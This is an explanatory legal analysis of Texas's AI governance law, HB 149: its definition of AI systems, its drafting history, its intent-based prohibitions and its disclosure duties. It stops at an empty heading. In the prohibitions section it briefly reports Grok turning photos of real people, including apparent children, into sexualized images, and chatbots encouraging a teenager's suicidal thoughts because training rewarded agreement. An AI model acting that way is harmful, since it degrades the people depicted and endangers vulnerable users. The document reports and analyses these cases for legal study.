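# The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (HB 149): definitions and duties

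## What the Act covers and what counts as an artificial intelligence system

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (TRAIGA), House Bill 149 of 2025, is a state law on the development and use of artificial intelligence. It prohibits a short list of uses, and nearly all of these prohibitions depend on what the person responsible intended. It also requires government agencies and health-care providers to tell people when an AI system is involved. The Act creates a testing program for new systems and an advisory council, and the state attorney general enforces it. Its main provisions are in chapters 551 to 554 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code.

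Representative Giovanni Capriglione, the bill's author in the Texas House, first proposed a much stricter law. On 28 October 2024 he released a draft *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* aimed at "high-risk" systems, meaning those that contribute to decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and housing. He filed a revised version, HB 1709, on 23 December 2024, but it never passed. HB 149, a far lighter bill with the same title, followed on 14 March 2025. The filing dates come from two entries in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws: *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* and *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act (2025 Update) (HB 149)*. The House passed HB 149 by 146 votes to 3 on 23 April 2025. The Senate amended it and passed it 31 to 0 on 23 May, and the House accepted the changes by 121 to 17 on 30 May. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on 22 June 2025, according to *Big Tech, Big Law* (2026),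 a survey of Texas AI regulation by the law firm Sidley Austin. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

### Who the Act binds

Under Section 551.002, the Act applies to anyone who advertises, promotes or does business in Texas, whose product or service Texas residents use, or who develops or deploys an AI system in the state. A company with no office in Texas is therefore covered once Texans use its product. Being covered does not in itself create a duty. For example, the Act applies to a bakery in Lubbock because it does business in the state, but the bakery has no duties under the Act if it has nothing to do with AI systems.

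A developer is a person who develops an AI system that anyone offers, sells, leases, gives or otherwise provides in Texas, including one released for free. A deployer is a person who deploys an AI system for use in Texas. The Act does not define "deploy", whereas HB 1709 defined it as putting a system into effect or commercializing it. The omission matters less than it might because little in the Act depends on whether a firm is a developer or a deployer, a distinction that would have determined which paperwork it owed under HB 1709. The Act's general prohibitions apply to any "person" who develops, deploys or, in one case, distributes a system.

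The Act defines a "consumer" as a Texas resident acting only in an individual or household context, which excludes anyone acting in a commercial or employment context. The October 2024 draft had counted every resident, and HB 1709 introduced the narrower wording. Under the narrower wording, a job applicant screened by an AI system is probably not a consumer. The ban on intentional discrimination still protects that applicant, since it covers protected classes of persons whatever they are doing. But the disclosure that government agencies owe and the complaint page that the attorney general must set up are for consumers.

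A governmental entity is any department, board, office or other administrative unit of the state, or of a local government, that exercises governmental functions. The term excludes hospital districts, institutions of higher education and university systems. The prohibitions on social scoring and on certain biometric identification apply only to governmental entities, so neither covers a public university. The House-passed bill did not define the term, and neither did Capriglione's bill (2025) as a Senate committee reported it on 21 May, so senators added the definition, with these exclusions, in the two days before their final vote. The disclosure section instead places its duty on a "governmental agency", a term the Act does not define.

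The Act creates a regulatory sandbox and an advisory council, and both have been slow to start. The sandbox lets a participant test an AI system for up to 36 months without the state licenses it would otherwise need. Participants report every quarter to the Department of Information Resources, the state's technology agency, which can extend the test for good cause. The state cannot waive the Act's own prohibitions and disclosure duties. The Texas Artificial Intelligence Council has seven members, three appointed by the governor, two by the lieutenant governor and two by the speaker of the House. It advises the legislature and trains public bodies but cannot make binding rules. In May 2026 Sidley Austin found that the department had yet to publicize a standard application portal for the sandbox. That summer the department's director told its board that appointments to the council were still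 pending, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. The sandbox in that headline is a separate one for public agencies, under Senate Bill 1964. A lack of funding may partly explain the delays. Section 9 of the Act excuses a state agency from any new duty in a year when the legislature has not specifically funded it. The Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note* (2025) put the bill's cost at about $24.9 million through August 2027 and recorded that the bill appropriated nothing. The department has since asked for about $7.1 million for AI work in 2028 and 2029, including sandbox programs and staff support for advisory bodies, according to GovTech's *DIR LAR Shows Shift From Cybersecurity Expansion to AI*.

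### The definition, element by element

The Act's scope depends on its definition of "artificial intelligence system". Section 551.001 defines the term as a machine-based system that, for an explicit or implicit objective, infers from the inputs it receives how to generate outputs that can influence a physical or virtual environment. These outputs include content, decisions, predictions and recommendations.

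Most of this definition excludes very little. "Machine-based" leaves out procedures people carry out by hand, such as a loan officer adding up points on a paper form. An objective may be explicit, like an instruction to minimize prediction errors, or implicit, like the polite style a language model learns from thousands of polite examples. It is hard to think of a working program that has neither. The list of outputs is open-ended. A system can qualify before it has influenced anything, because its outputs need only be able to influence an environment, and even an email inbox can count as a virtual environment.

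The definition therefore depends almost entirely on the word "infers", which the Act does not define. The system must infer *how to generate* its outputs, which is more than producing them. On a narrow reading, the system must have worked out its own method from data. A machine-learning model does this in training, when a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers fit a set of examples. Most models stop learning before release, and what users later type does not change the method, so the narrow reading has to count the training data among the system's inputs. That seems natural enough, but the text does not settle it.

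A wide reading of the definition covers any system that works out from each input what output to give, which would include thermostats and almost all software. Section 551.003 requires the Act to be construed broadly to serve its purposes, which slightly favors this reading. But a definition that covered all software would make the word "infers" redundant, and courts usually try to avoid that result. The narrow reading looks better, though Texas courts have had little occasion to choose between the two. Sidley Austin knew of no enforcement action under the Act as of May 2026.

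Some ordinary cases show where the difference bites.

A chatbot built on a large language model is an AI system on either reading, because it learned its method through training and it generates content. On the narrow reading, however, the Act does not cover a menu bot that walks callers through a script written by a person, and a state agency that runs one need not disclose it.

A spam filter trained on messages that users marked as junk is also covered. It predicts which messages are junk and moves them, which changes a virtual environment. A filter that only blocks a fixed list of addresses is not covered, because it does not infer how to sort messages.

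Credit scoring is harder. Suppose a lender fits a logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, to the records of 100,000 past loans. The computer estimates the chance of default as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₙxₙ)),

where the x's are facts about the borrower, such as income and missed payments, and the b's are weights that the computer chooses to fit the past defaults as closely as it can. The weights are the "how", and a machine derived them from data, so the score looks like the output of an AI system. The lender's lawyer has a reply: once the weights are fixed, the thing in use is one line of arithmetic that anyone could type into a spreadsheet. There is some official support for this abroad. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, on the EU's very similar definition, place some established uses of linear and logistic regression outside it as basic data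 processing. But the reply proves too much. A frozen neural network is also just arithmetic, only a great deal more of it, and nobody thinks the Act leaves those out. The better view is probably that a fitted credit score is covered, and that a scorecard whose weights a committee picked by judgment is not.

On the narrow reading, a fixed spreadsheet formula, such as one that multiplies a price by a tax rate, is not an AI system, because a person supplied the whole method. Colorado's 2024 law offers weak evidence against that reading. It uses the same definition as Texas, then lists calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers as technologies that are not *high-risk* AI systems unless they make, or are a substantial factor in, an important decision about a consumer. Exempting spreadsheets would be unnecessary if they could never be AI systems. But Capriglione put nearly the same list into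 HB 1709, where an AI system had to involve machine learning, which no ordinary calculator does. The lists therefore look like cautious drafting, not a guide to the main definition. A spreadsheet that fits a trend line to its data is in the same position as the credit score.

### How the wording changed

The inference test was the third attempt at a definition. Capriglione's October 2024 draft required a machine-based system to perceive an environment through data and interpret what it found, so as to act or to imitate intelligent behavior toward a specific goal. The system also had to learn and adapt by analyzing how its earlier actions had affected that environment. This fits a robot that learns by trial and error, but it poorly describes most of the systems the draft was meant to regulate. A résumé screener or a credit model typically learns from old records and gets no data on the effects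 of its own decisions. Taken literally, the definition would have excluded many obvious high-risk systems from the draft's heavy duties.

HB 1709 fixed this by defining an AI system as the use of machine learning and related technologies that train statistical models on data, so that computers can perform tasks people associate with human intelligence or perception. It gave computer vision, speech or language processing, and content generation as examples. HB 149 kept that wording almost unchanged, and it remained in the text that Capriglione, Button and colleagues took through the House in April 2025. This definition plainly excludes the fixed formula. The credit score does rely on a trained statistical model, so the argument would have been over whether judging a borrower is a task that calls for human intelligence.

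The Senate Committee on Business and Commerce added the present definition. Senator Donna Campbell offered a substitute for the whole bill, which the committee reported on 21 May 2025 by 11 votes to 0, and its inference wording is identical to the Act's. The committee's reason for the change is less clear. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), the official summary of the substitute, mentions AI systems that may compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make erroneous decisions, but it repeats that statement of intent from the original bill, and its entry for section 551.001 notes only that the section defines the term.

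Texas most likely chose this definition because other governments already used the same language. It matches, word for word, the definition in the final amended text of Senate Bill 24-205, the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). The borrowing is odd because HB 149 had just dropped most of the duties that made the earlier Texas bills resemble Colorado's. But it may also have been an easy choice, since a broad definition burdens businesses much less when so few obligations depend on it.

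The Texas and Colorado definitions descend from one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, revised in November 2023. Like them, the OECD text describes a machine-based system that has explicit or implicit objectives and infers from its input how to generate output. It then adds that AI systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment. Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act includes both ideas in the definition itself, requiring that a system be designed to operate with some level of autonomy and stating that it "may" show adaptiveness. Texas and Colorado mention neither, which on paper makes their definition slightly wider than Europe's, although a system that infers its own method will nearly always have some autonomy.

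A more useful difference is in the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, where Recital 12 states that the term "AI system" should not cover systems that only execute rules written by people. This excludes the tax formula and the scripted menu bot. Texas has no equivalent, so a lawyer there has to reach the same conclusion from the word "infers" in the definition.

### No threshold

The Texas definition applies regardless of a system's size, capability, profitability or danger. California's SB 53 also defines AI in terms of inference, but its duties fall on developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. The earlier Texas bills, the October 2024 draft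 and HB 1709, exempted small businesses, as the federal Small Business Administration defines them, and reserved their main duties for high-risk systems. The Act has no small-business exemption or high-risk category, so a student who gives away a homemade image classifier in Austin is a developer in the same sense as the largest AI company.

The Act demands so little that this breadth is not absurd. A student who builds a classifier breaks the law only if they build it with one of the forbidden intentions, and the disclosure duties fall on public agencies and health-care providers. For most private companies, then, whether a regression counts as AI makes no practical difference.

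The limits of the definition matter more to public bodies because the same definition governs the inventories of AI systems that state agencies must now include in reviews of their technology. It also applies to the periodic reviews that help decide whether an agency should continue to exist. An official whose agency uses an old regression model, for example, has to decide whether to list it.

The definition also determines how much power cities and counties have lost. Section 552.003 overrides any local ordinance or rule on the use of AI systems, regardless of intent. New York City's Local Law 144, for example, imposes obligations on employers who use automated hiring tools, whether or not they intend to discriminate. Houston could not adopt a similar law for any tool within the definition, so the broad wording reduces regulation in this case. A city that wanted to regulate scoring software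 would have to argue that the software makes no inferences and therefore falls outside the definition.

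## Prohibited uses and the intent each one requires

Sections 552.052 to 552.057 of the Business and Commerce Code contain the Act's prohibitions. Four apply to any person. The bans on social scoring and biometric identification apply only to governmental entities, though the biometric section also covers private companies through a cross-reference to an older law.

The developer's or deployer's intent usually matters more than what happened. The Texas Legislature described this intent in several ways and did not define any of them. The nearest definition is in section 6.03 of the Texas Penal Code, under which people act intentionally when it is their "conscious objective or desire" to do something or to bring about a result. People who are only aware that a result is reasonably certain act *knowingly*, which is a lower standard. Because the Act is a civil law, a court need not use these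 definitions, but it would probably start with them.

| Section | Whom it binds | Wording | What a court would have to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 552.052, incitement | Anyone who develops or deploys | "intentionally aims" | The person wanted the system to push people toward self-harm, harming others or crime |
| 552.053, social scoring | Governmental entities that use or deploy | "with the intent" | The entity meant to produce a social score, whether or not it meant any harm |
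| 552.054, biometric identification | Governmental entities that develop or deploy | "for the purpose of" | The system's purpose was to identify a particular person |
| 552.055, constitutional rights | Anyone who develops or deploys | "sole intent" | Impairing constitutional rights was the only aim |
| 552.056, discrimination | Anyone who develops or deploys | "with the intent" | The person meant to discriminate unlawfully, perhaps among other aims |
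| 552.057(1), sexual images | Anyone who develops or distributes | "sole intent" | Making or distributing the unlawful material was the only aim |
| 552.057(2), sexual chat imitating a child | Anyone who develops or distributes | "intentionally" | Probably that the person meant the system to hold such conversations |

Section 552.056 requires an intent to discriminate, but it need not be the sole intent. A landlord who builds a tenant screener partly to save time and partly to keep out Muslims has the required intent. If the section required sole intent, the landlord's wish to save time would be a complete defense.

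### Incitement to self-harm, violence or crime

Section 552.052 bans developing or deploying an AI system with the deliberate aim of inciting or encouraging people to harm themselves, hurt others or commit crimes. A violation does not require that anyone be hurt. For example, someone who trains a chatbot on extremist propaganda and releases it to recruit people violates the section even if it has not recruited anyone.

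The section does not apply to a chatbot that encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts because its training rewarded agreement. Its maker did not want that result, however bad the outcome. If the company learns of such conversations and changes nothing, the state could argue that it had come to accept them as part of the product. But the evidence would more likely show that the company aimed to keep users engaged and tolerated the danger.

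The word "encourage" may also be too broad under the First Amendment. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the government can punish advocacy of lawbreaking only when the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Section 552.002 forbids reading the chapter to impose a requirement that adversely affects free speech, so a court would probably read "encourage" narrowly in a case about political or fictional text.

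HB 1709 banned subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that had the objective *or the effect* of distorting people's behavior and causing significant harm. It also banned systems that inferred sensitive attributes, such as religion, from biometric identifiers. HB 149 never included the ban on inferring attributes, and it replaced the manipulation rule with the incitement ban. As filed, HB 149 also barred AI systems from intentionally using deceptive trade practices, but the House committee removed this provision, according to its analysis. The removal changed little, because the state's general consumer protection law covers deception with or without AI.

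### Social scoring by government

A governmental entity may not use or deploy an AI system that evaluates people on their social behavior or personal characteristics with the intent to give them a social score. The prohibition applies only if the score leads or may lead to bad treatment in an unrelated social context, treatment that is unjustified or disproportionate to the behavior, or the infringement of a legal right. Any dispute would be about these consequences rather than intent, since an agency that buys scoring software plainly means to score people.

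It would probably be illegal for a city to rank residents by their library fines and noise complaints and then send low scorers to the back of the queue for building permits, because the permits are unrelated to that behavior. A score that uses a defendant's missed court dates to estimate whether they will miss trial applies the behavior in the context where it occurred, so a challenger would have to show that the treatment was disproportionate or infringed a right.

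HB 1709 applied the ban on social scoring to everyone and did not require any bad consequence. HB 149 as filed in the Texas Legislature limited the ban to government and required all three consequences together, which would have made it very hard to break. The House committee then made any one of them sufficient. Private companies can still calculate social scores, and a vendor can build a scoring system for a city without breaking this section, which covers only the city's use and deployment.

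### Biometric identification and the consent law

Section 552.054 limits when governmental entities may develop or deploy AI to identify a specific individual without that person's consent, whether through biometric data or through images gathered from the internet or other public sources. The ban applies only if the gathering would infringe a right that the person already has under the federal or state constitution or another law. A good motive does not exempt a system from the ban, since one built to find missing children still has the purpose of identifying them.

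The definition of "biometric data" weakens the section further. It includes fingerprints, voiceprints and iris patterns, but excludes photographs, recordings and any data generated from them. Face recognition normally works by turning a photograph into a set of measurements, so most of it falls outside the definition. The section's wording on gathering images could still apply to a police search through pictures scraped from social media, but only if a court decided that collecting publicly posted pictures infringed someone's rights, which would often be hard to argue.

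Subsection (c) extends section 552.054 to private companies by making any violation of section 503.001, the state's biometric privacy law, a violation of section 552.054 as well. Section 503.001 forbids anyone to capture a fingerprint, voiceprint, eye scan or record of hand or face geometry for a commercial purpose without informing the person and getting consent. It does not require an intent to harm. Read literally, subsection (c) would cover a gym that violated section 503.001 with a fingerprint scanner that contains no AI.

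The Act also changes section 503.001. A picture on the internet, such as a group photograph posted by a friend, does not by itself show that a person in it was informed and consented, unless that person made it public. A Senate committee added the exception for people's own posts, which was not in the text the House passed. The exception leaves open whether a public selfie amounts to consent or is only evidence of it.

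A new exemption lets developers use biometric identifiers to train, test and offer AI models without the usual consent, unless someone uses or deploys the system to identify a specific individual. A second new exemption covers AI developed or deployed to prevent or investigate fraud, security incidents, harassment or any other illegal activity. This second exemption has no exception for identification, so a shop could argue that it may match customers' faces against a list of known shoplifters without their consent. If a company captures an identifier for training and later uses it for another commercial purpose, the older law's rules on possession, destruction and penalties apply again.

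### Constitutional rights in place of political viewpoints

Section 552.055 forbids anyone to develop or deploy an AI system with the sole intent that it infringe, restrict or otherwise impair rights guaranteed by the US Constitution. It replaced much more ambitious language in HB 149 as filed, which would have banned AI that intentionally discriminated by political viewpoint and barred online services from using AI to block, demonetize, "debank" or demote users for their political speech. *Texas AI Bill 2.0*, an analysis by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, called the idea a popular rallying cry among conservatives.

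The House committee kept the ban but weakened it. The Texas Civil Justice League's *AI Regulatory Legislation Clears House Committee* lists the ban as section 552.055. The committee's version exempted speech that violated a developer's or deployer's public terms of service, so a platform could have kept removing political posts if its terms prohibited them. House members then adopted a floor amendment, recorded by the Texas Legislature, that replaced more than a page of this text with one sentence, which is the present rule.

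The amendment includes no explanation, but the older wording was legally risky. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about an earlier Texas social media law, the US Supreme Court treated a platform's choices about which posts to show as expression that the First Amendment protects. Much of the viewpoint ban would have faced the same First Amendment problem.

The replacement restricts private companies very little. With few exceptions, such as the ban on slavery, the Constitution limits only what government can do, so a social network that deletes a post does not infringe the user's constitutional rights. Late in the process, the Senate added subsection (b), which says that the section does not create or expand any constitutional right. A public body can infringe these rights, but a sheriff who used AI to track journalists would claim to be protecting public safety. If the court accepted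 public safety as even part of the aim, the intent to infringe rights would not be "sole".

### Discrimination and disparate impact

Section 552.056 prohibits anyone from developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate against a protected class in violation of state or federal law. Protected characteristics include race, color, national origin, sex, age, religion and disability. Because the discrimination must already be unlawful, the section prohibits little that was previously legal. However, it gives the attorney general a new way to enforce the law, and it applies directly to developers who build discriminatory tools for others to use.

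Under subsection (c), a disparate impact is not enough by itself to prove intent. A disparate impact is a worse outcome for a protected group, intended or not. Suppose a landlord's screening model rejects everyone with a past eviction filing, and Black applicants in that city are more likely to have one. The model does not use race, and the landlord may never have thought about it. Under the federal Fair Housing Act, applicants can challenge the policy without proving a motive, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*. The landlord would then have to justify the policy. Under section 552.056, the attorney general would lose if the disparity were the only evidence.

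The phrase "by itself" means the disparity can still be used as evidence of intent. In constitutional cases, courts combine it with other signs of motive, such as a suspicious sequence of events or a departure from normal procedure. An email might show that the landlord chose eviction filings *because* they would exclude Black tenants. Knowing about the effect is weaker evidence. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), the Supreme Court held that intentional discrimination means acting "because of" the effect on a group, and not merely "in spite of" it. If Texas courts follow that approach, a company that tests its model, finds a disparity and releases it anyway for business reasons has probably not broken the Act. Testing for bias would therefore not be enough to prove the case against the company. Subsection (c) applies only "for purposes of this section", so it does not affect claims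 under other civil rights laws.

Insurers and banks get different exemptions. The section does not apply to an insurer providing insurance services if the insurer is *subject to* laws on unfair discrimination or unfair practices in insurance. The House committee added this exemption, which also mentions developers of systems that insurers use. The Senate committee added a provision that treats a federally insured bank as compliant if it *complies with* all federal and state banking laws. The bank's protection therefore depends on its conduct, but breaking a banking law does not by itself mean the bank has discriminated. A lender without federal deposit insurance cannot rely on the bank exemption.

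### Sexual images of children and other deepfakes

Section 552.057(1) prohibits anyone from developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing, helping to produce, or distributing sexual material that violates either of two Penal Code sections.

Section 43.26, the child pornography offense, covers people who knowingly possess, view or promote visual material of a child under 18 engaging in sexual conduct. Visual material includes photographs, film and images transmitted to a screen, according to an extract quoted by the Texas Public Policy Foundation (2025), a think tank. Since 2023 the offense has expressly covered computer-made material that uses the image of a real, recognizable child. A 2025 law, Senate Bill 1621, dealt with computer-generated children.

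Section 21.165 is the sexual deepfake offense, and it protects adults as well as children. Senate Bill 1361 created it in 2023, making it a crime to knowingly produce or electronically distribute a deepfake video that shows a person's intimate parts or sexual conduct without that person's effective consent. Amendments in 2025 extended the offense to other visual media, so the Act's phrase "deep fake videos or images" fits the amended version better than the original. Under Texas law, a reference to another statute normally includes later amendments, so the Act's ban expands when the legislature broadens these offenses.

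The ban on the tools became much narrower during drafting. An earlier bill, HB 1709, would have barred anyone from developing or deploying an AI system that produced such material, helped to produce it or was "capable of producing" it, regardless of intent. A strong image model can usually combine things it learned separately, such as nudity and a child's face, and no developer can be certain that every safeguard will hold. Taken literally, the clause would have outlawed many general image generators.

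HB 149 as filed replaced a test of capability with one of "sole intent", but it also listed marketing materials and terms of use as factors in judging a system's "primary purpose or function". The House committee told courts to consider the same evidence when deciding whether the intent was sole. A House amendment at third reading then removed that instruction, though courts can still consider advertising because it is ordinary evidence of intent.

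The remaining test can be hard to meet even for a dedicated tool. Suppose an app is advertised as undressing photographs of schoolgirls and does nothing else. Its developer could argue that the aim was to make money. A court should reject this, because profit is the motive for making the images, while making them is still the app's purpose. Now suppose the developer advertises an app that undresses anyone, but its terms require the subject to be a consenting adult. Some of its possible output is then lawful, and the developer can claim to have intended that output. The state would have to prove that the requirement was a sham.

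Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is an even harder case. Around the start of January 2026, when the Act took effect, users of the social network X asked Grok to edit photographs of real people into sexualized images, and it often did. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million such images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The writer Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York, alleging among other things that Grok had altered a photograph of her at 14 to put her in a bikini. In mid-January, X announced measures to stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

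Section 552.057(1) would almost certainly not apply to xAI on these facts. Grok answers questions, writes code and draws harmless pictures, so producing unlawful images cannot have been xAI's only aim. The state could try to treat the image editor as a separate AI system, which the Act's broad definition might allow, but the editor also had many lawful uses. Evidence that the company knew about the images and reacted slowly would show carelessness or indifference, not sole intent. Many of the images may also fall outside the two offenses, because a picture of a child in a bikini can be degrading without showing sexual conduct or exposed intimate parts.

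Other laws cover part of what section 552.057(1) leaves out, and they matter more than that section for a general image generator. A user who knowingly makes a qualifying image can be prosecuted under section 43.26 or 21.165, regardless of the developer's intent. Senate Bill 20 of 2025 created another offense, section 43.235, for obscene material that appears to depict a child, including cartoons and AI images of children who do not exist. Senate Bill 441 of the same year lets victims of intimate deepfakes sue the people responsible and, in some circumstances, the operators of apps and websites. House Bill 581 requires commercial websites with tools for making sexual images to check that users are adults and that any real person depicted is a consenting adult.

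### Chatbots that imitate children

Section 552.057(2) prohibits anyone from intentionally developing or distributing an AI system that, while impersonating or imitating a child under 18, engages in text-based conversations that simulate or describe sexual conduct. The prohibition applies even if the user is an adult or the child is fictional. The provision does not include the word "sole", so a companion app with many lawful characters could violate it by offering one that is a sexualized child.

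The House added this ban at third reading and applied it to any system "capable of engaging" in such conversation. That would have covered nearly every large language model, because users can sometimes bypass a model's safeguards. The Senate committee's report on the bill changed the words to "engages in". *Texas 89th Legislature*, a summary of the session by the law firm Jackson Walker, still uses the older phrase, which makes the ban look broader than it is.

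The scope of "intentionally" remains unclear. If it applies only to developing or distributing the system, almost every developer meets the test, and a single conversation that a user tricked the system into having could be a violation. If it also applies to the conversations, the state must show that the developer meant the system to have them. The US Supreme Court took the second approach to "knowingly" in a federal child pornography statute in *United States v. X-Citement Video* (1994), partly to avoid punishing people who did not know what they were distributing. A Texas court would have similar reasons to do so, especially because sexual text about invented characters has more constitutional protection than images of real children.

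### Misuse by another person

Section 552.105(e)(1), which the House committee added, protects a defendant when another person uses the defendant's AI system in a way the chapter prohibits. The text of this defense does not mention good faith or require the defendant to have taken any precautions. The Texas Civil Justice League, which followed the bill for its members, nevertheless praised the committee's additions for protecting "defendants operating in good faith".

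The defense for misuse by others adds little protection for an ordinary developer, since a stranger's misuse is poor evidence of the developer's own intent, but it could give far too much protection to a developer who intended the misuse. For example, users of an undressing app upload the photographs and request the images themselves. If their misuse always excused the developer, the ban on tools that assist in producing such images would rarely apply to anyone. A court could avoid this by reading the defense to mean that developers are not liable for what others do but remain liable for what they themselves set out to do.

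Section 551.003 supports that reading because it says to construe the Act broadly and lists protecting people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks" among the Act's purposes. That purpose is hard to reconcile with prohibitions that require intent, because foreseeable risk is a negligence concept and a developer can foresee a harm without intending it. A court can interpret vague words such as "encourage" or "distribute" broadly in the state's favor, but it cannot reasonably ignore the word "sole".

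### The argument over intent

An AI system can produce very harmful outcomes without violating the Act's prohibitions, and some violations require no harmful outcome. A statement quoted in Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers approve sweeping AI bill* called the Act an "outcomes-based" framework, which is nearly the opposite of how the prohibitions work.

The main objection is that a rule about intent is weakest where AI is most likely to do harm. Large companies rarely set out to hurt people. They release products with known faults, through decisions made by many employees who each have an ordinary commercial reason for their part. Even a company with a bad aim can usually also point to a decent one, which is enough to defeat a "sole intent" clause. These clauses may therefore catch only people who carelessly reveal a criminal purpose, and criminal law can often deal with them already.

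Supporters valued a rule that companies could follow. The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *TPPF Celebrates Passage of HB 149 out of the Texas House* praised the bill's "regulatory certainty". The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers push to regulate AI in government and the tech industry* (2025) reported that Kevin Welch, president of the digital-rights group EFF-Austin, liked the bill's focus on "real harms". A developer knows its own purposes but cannot know everything that millions of users will do with a general-purpose model. A rule based on capability would have forced honest developers to choose between breaking the law and withdrawing useful products from Texas.

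That is a good reason to reject "capable of producing", but it does not justify "sole intent". The legislature could have chosen a standard between the two. It could have used the "primary purpose" language from the bill as filed, or made developers liable if they knew that a system was producing unlawful images and failed to take reasonable steps to stop it. Either rule would have protected the developer of a general image generator with working safeguards, but only the knowledge rule would have given the state a plausible case over Grok.

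## Disclosure duties and enforcement

Section 552.051 contains the only duties in chapter 552 that require regulated parties to act. A government agency must tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system, and a health-care provider must tell patients when one is used in their care. Neither duty depends on intent, so an agency that forgets to give notice has violated the Act.

### Notice from government agencies

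A governmental agency that makes available an AI system meant to interact with consumers must tell each consumer, before or at the time of the interaction, that they are interacting with an AI system. The notice must be clear, conspicuous and in plain language. It may not use a "dark pattern", which is an interface design that substantially impairs people's ability to choose for themselves. The agency can give the notice through a hyperlink to a separate web page.

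The agency must give the notice even if it would be obvious to a reasonable consumer that they are dealing with an AI system. This avoids disputes about what counts as obvious and protects people who would miss signs that most users would notice.

Suppose a city puts a chatbot built on a language model on its permits page, and a homeowner asks it whether a six-foot fence needs a permit. A line above the text box reading "You are chatting with an AI system, not a city employee" would satisfy the section. So would a prominent link there labeled "This is an AI assistant". A gray link labeled "Terms" at the foot of the page probably would not, because the link must be conspicuous. The city must give notice even if it calls the bot PermitBot and gives it a robot's face. A contractor who asks the same question for a client is not a consumer, because he is acting commercially, but the city cannot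 easily tell the two apart and would be wise to show everyone the notice.

The city does not have to explain in the notice who built the chatbot or how often it is wrong. It does not need the homeowner's consent either, as the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright points out in *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025). The duty covers only systems meant to interact with consumers. If the city uses another model to pick out suspicious permit applications, it does not have to tell the applicants, although that model may affect them far more than the chatbot does.

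It is unclear whether a city owes this duty, because section 552.051 uses the undefined term "governmental agency" instead of "governmental entity", which includes local government. If the terms differ, a city could argue that it is not an agency, citing the Act's statement of purpose, which mentions notice about AI use by "state agencies". In that case, a public university might owe the duty despite its exemption, because that exemption is part of the definition of "governmental entity".

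Norton Rose Fulbright treats the two terms as equivalent, so it reads the law as exempting hospital districts and institutions of higher education from the notice requirement. The drafting history suggests the mismatch was an accident. The House version already used "governmental agency" in this section and defined neither term. The Senate then added a definition of "entity" but did not change "governmental agency." A court would probably read the terms together, which would cover the city and exempt the university. Until one does, a university can remove the risk by adding a one-sentence notice to its chatbot.

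### Notice from health-care providers

Under subsection (f), when an AI system "is used in relation to health care service or treatment", the provider must give the disclosure to the patient or the patient's personal representative, such as a young child's parent. The provider must do this no later than the date it first provides the service or treatment or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible.

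A clinic that uses software to listen to appointments and draft doctors' notes must tell new patients about it by the end of the day of their first visit, and check-in is the natural time to do so. Norton Rose Fulbright notes that the wording may also allow notice shortly after treatment, although the software would already have processed the whole conversation by then. In an emergency, such as when a patient arrives unconscious after a car crash, staff can begin treatment and explain later. The deadline is a poor fit for existing patients, whose date of first service passed before the clinic adopted the software, so it is sensible to give them notice at their next visit.

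The content of the notice is also awkward. Subsection (f) requires "the disclosure under Subsection (b)", a statement that the consumer is interacting with an AI system. But when software takes notes during a visit, the patient is talking to a doctor, so reciting the statutory words would confuse people. The statement "We use an AI system to draft notes of your visit" is more accurate and serves the evident purpose of the disclosure.

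The clinic may want to put that sentence in its intake forms. The House text expressly allowed the notice to go in the paperwork that patients sign when their care begins, but the Senate dropped that line when it added subsection (f). Norton Rose Fulbright still cites a bill analysis as a sign that forms may be enough. The wording it quotes matches the Senate Research Center's analysis of 30 April 2025, which described the House text, so it is weak evidence of what the final law means. However, the final text does not forbid forms. A separate sentence near the top of the first page is probably acceptable, but one on page nine of a liability waiver is probably not conspicuous. The firm also warns that telling every patient that AI "may" be used could fall short, because the duty concerns a system that *is* used.

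### Private clinics and the words "in relation to"

Most of the practical effect of subsection (f) depends on whether it binds private providers. Norton Rose Fulbright reads it as binding them and expects most, if not all, to need a notice eventually. *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation* (Cruz Melendez, Levi and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for the law firm Skadden, lists only the duty of government agencies and does not mention providers.

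A private clinic that ignores the disclosure duty in subsection (f) is taking a real risk, because the stronger reading is that the duty covers private providers as well as public ones. The Senate gave the subsection its own subject, "the provider of the service or treatment", and did not limit it to public providers. The section also defines health care services by whether the individual providing them has a license, registration or certification, not by who employs that individual. And if hospital districts and university hospitals are exempt, a rule for public providers alone would cover few providers. The argument for excluding private clinics is that subsection (f) borrows its disclosure from subsection (b), which binds only agencies, and that the House text mentioned health care only as a setting in which an agency might give its notice.

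The phrase "in relation to" has no clear limit. It surely covers software that looks for tumors in scans, and almost certainly the note-drafting tool, whose output goes into the patient's record. Models that predict missed appointments or assign billing codes are harder to classify. The clinic's spam filter may also be an AI system, and it sometimes handles messages from patients. The Act does not limit the duty to systems whose output bears on a patient's care or medical record, but a court could reasonably do so, because notices about every piece of office software would tell patients very little.

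### SB 1188

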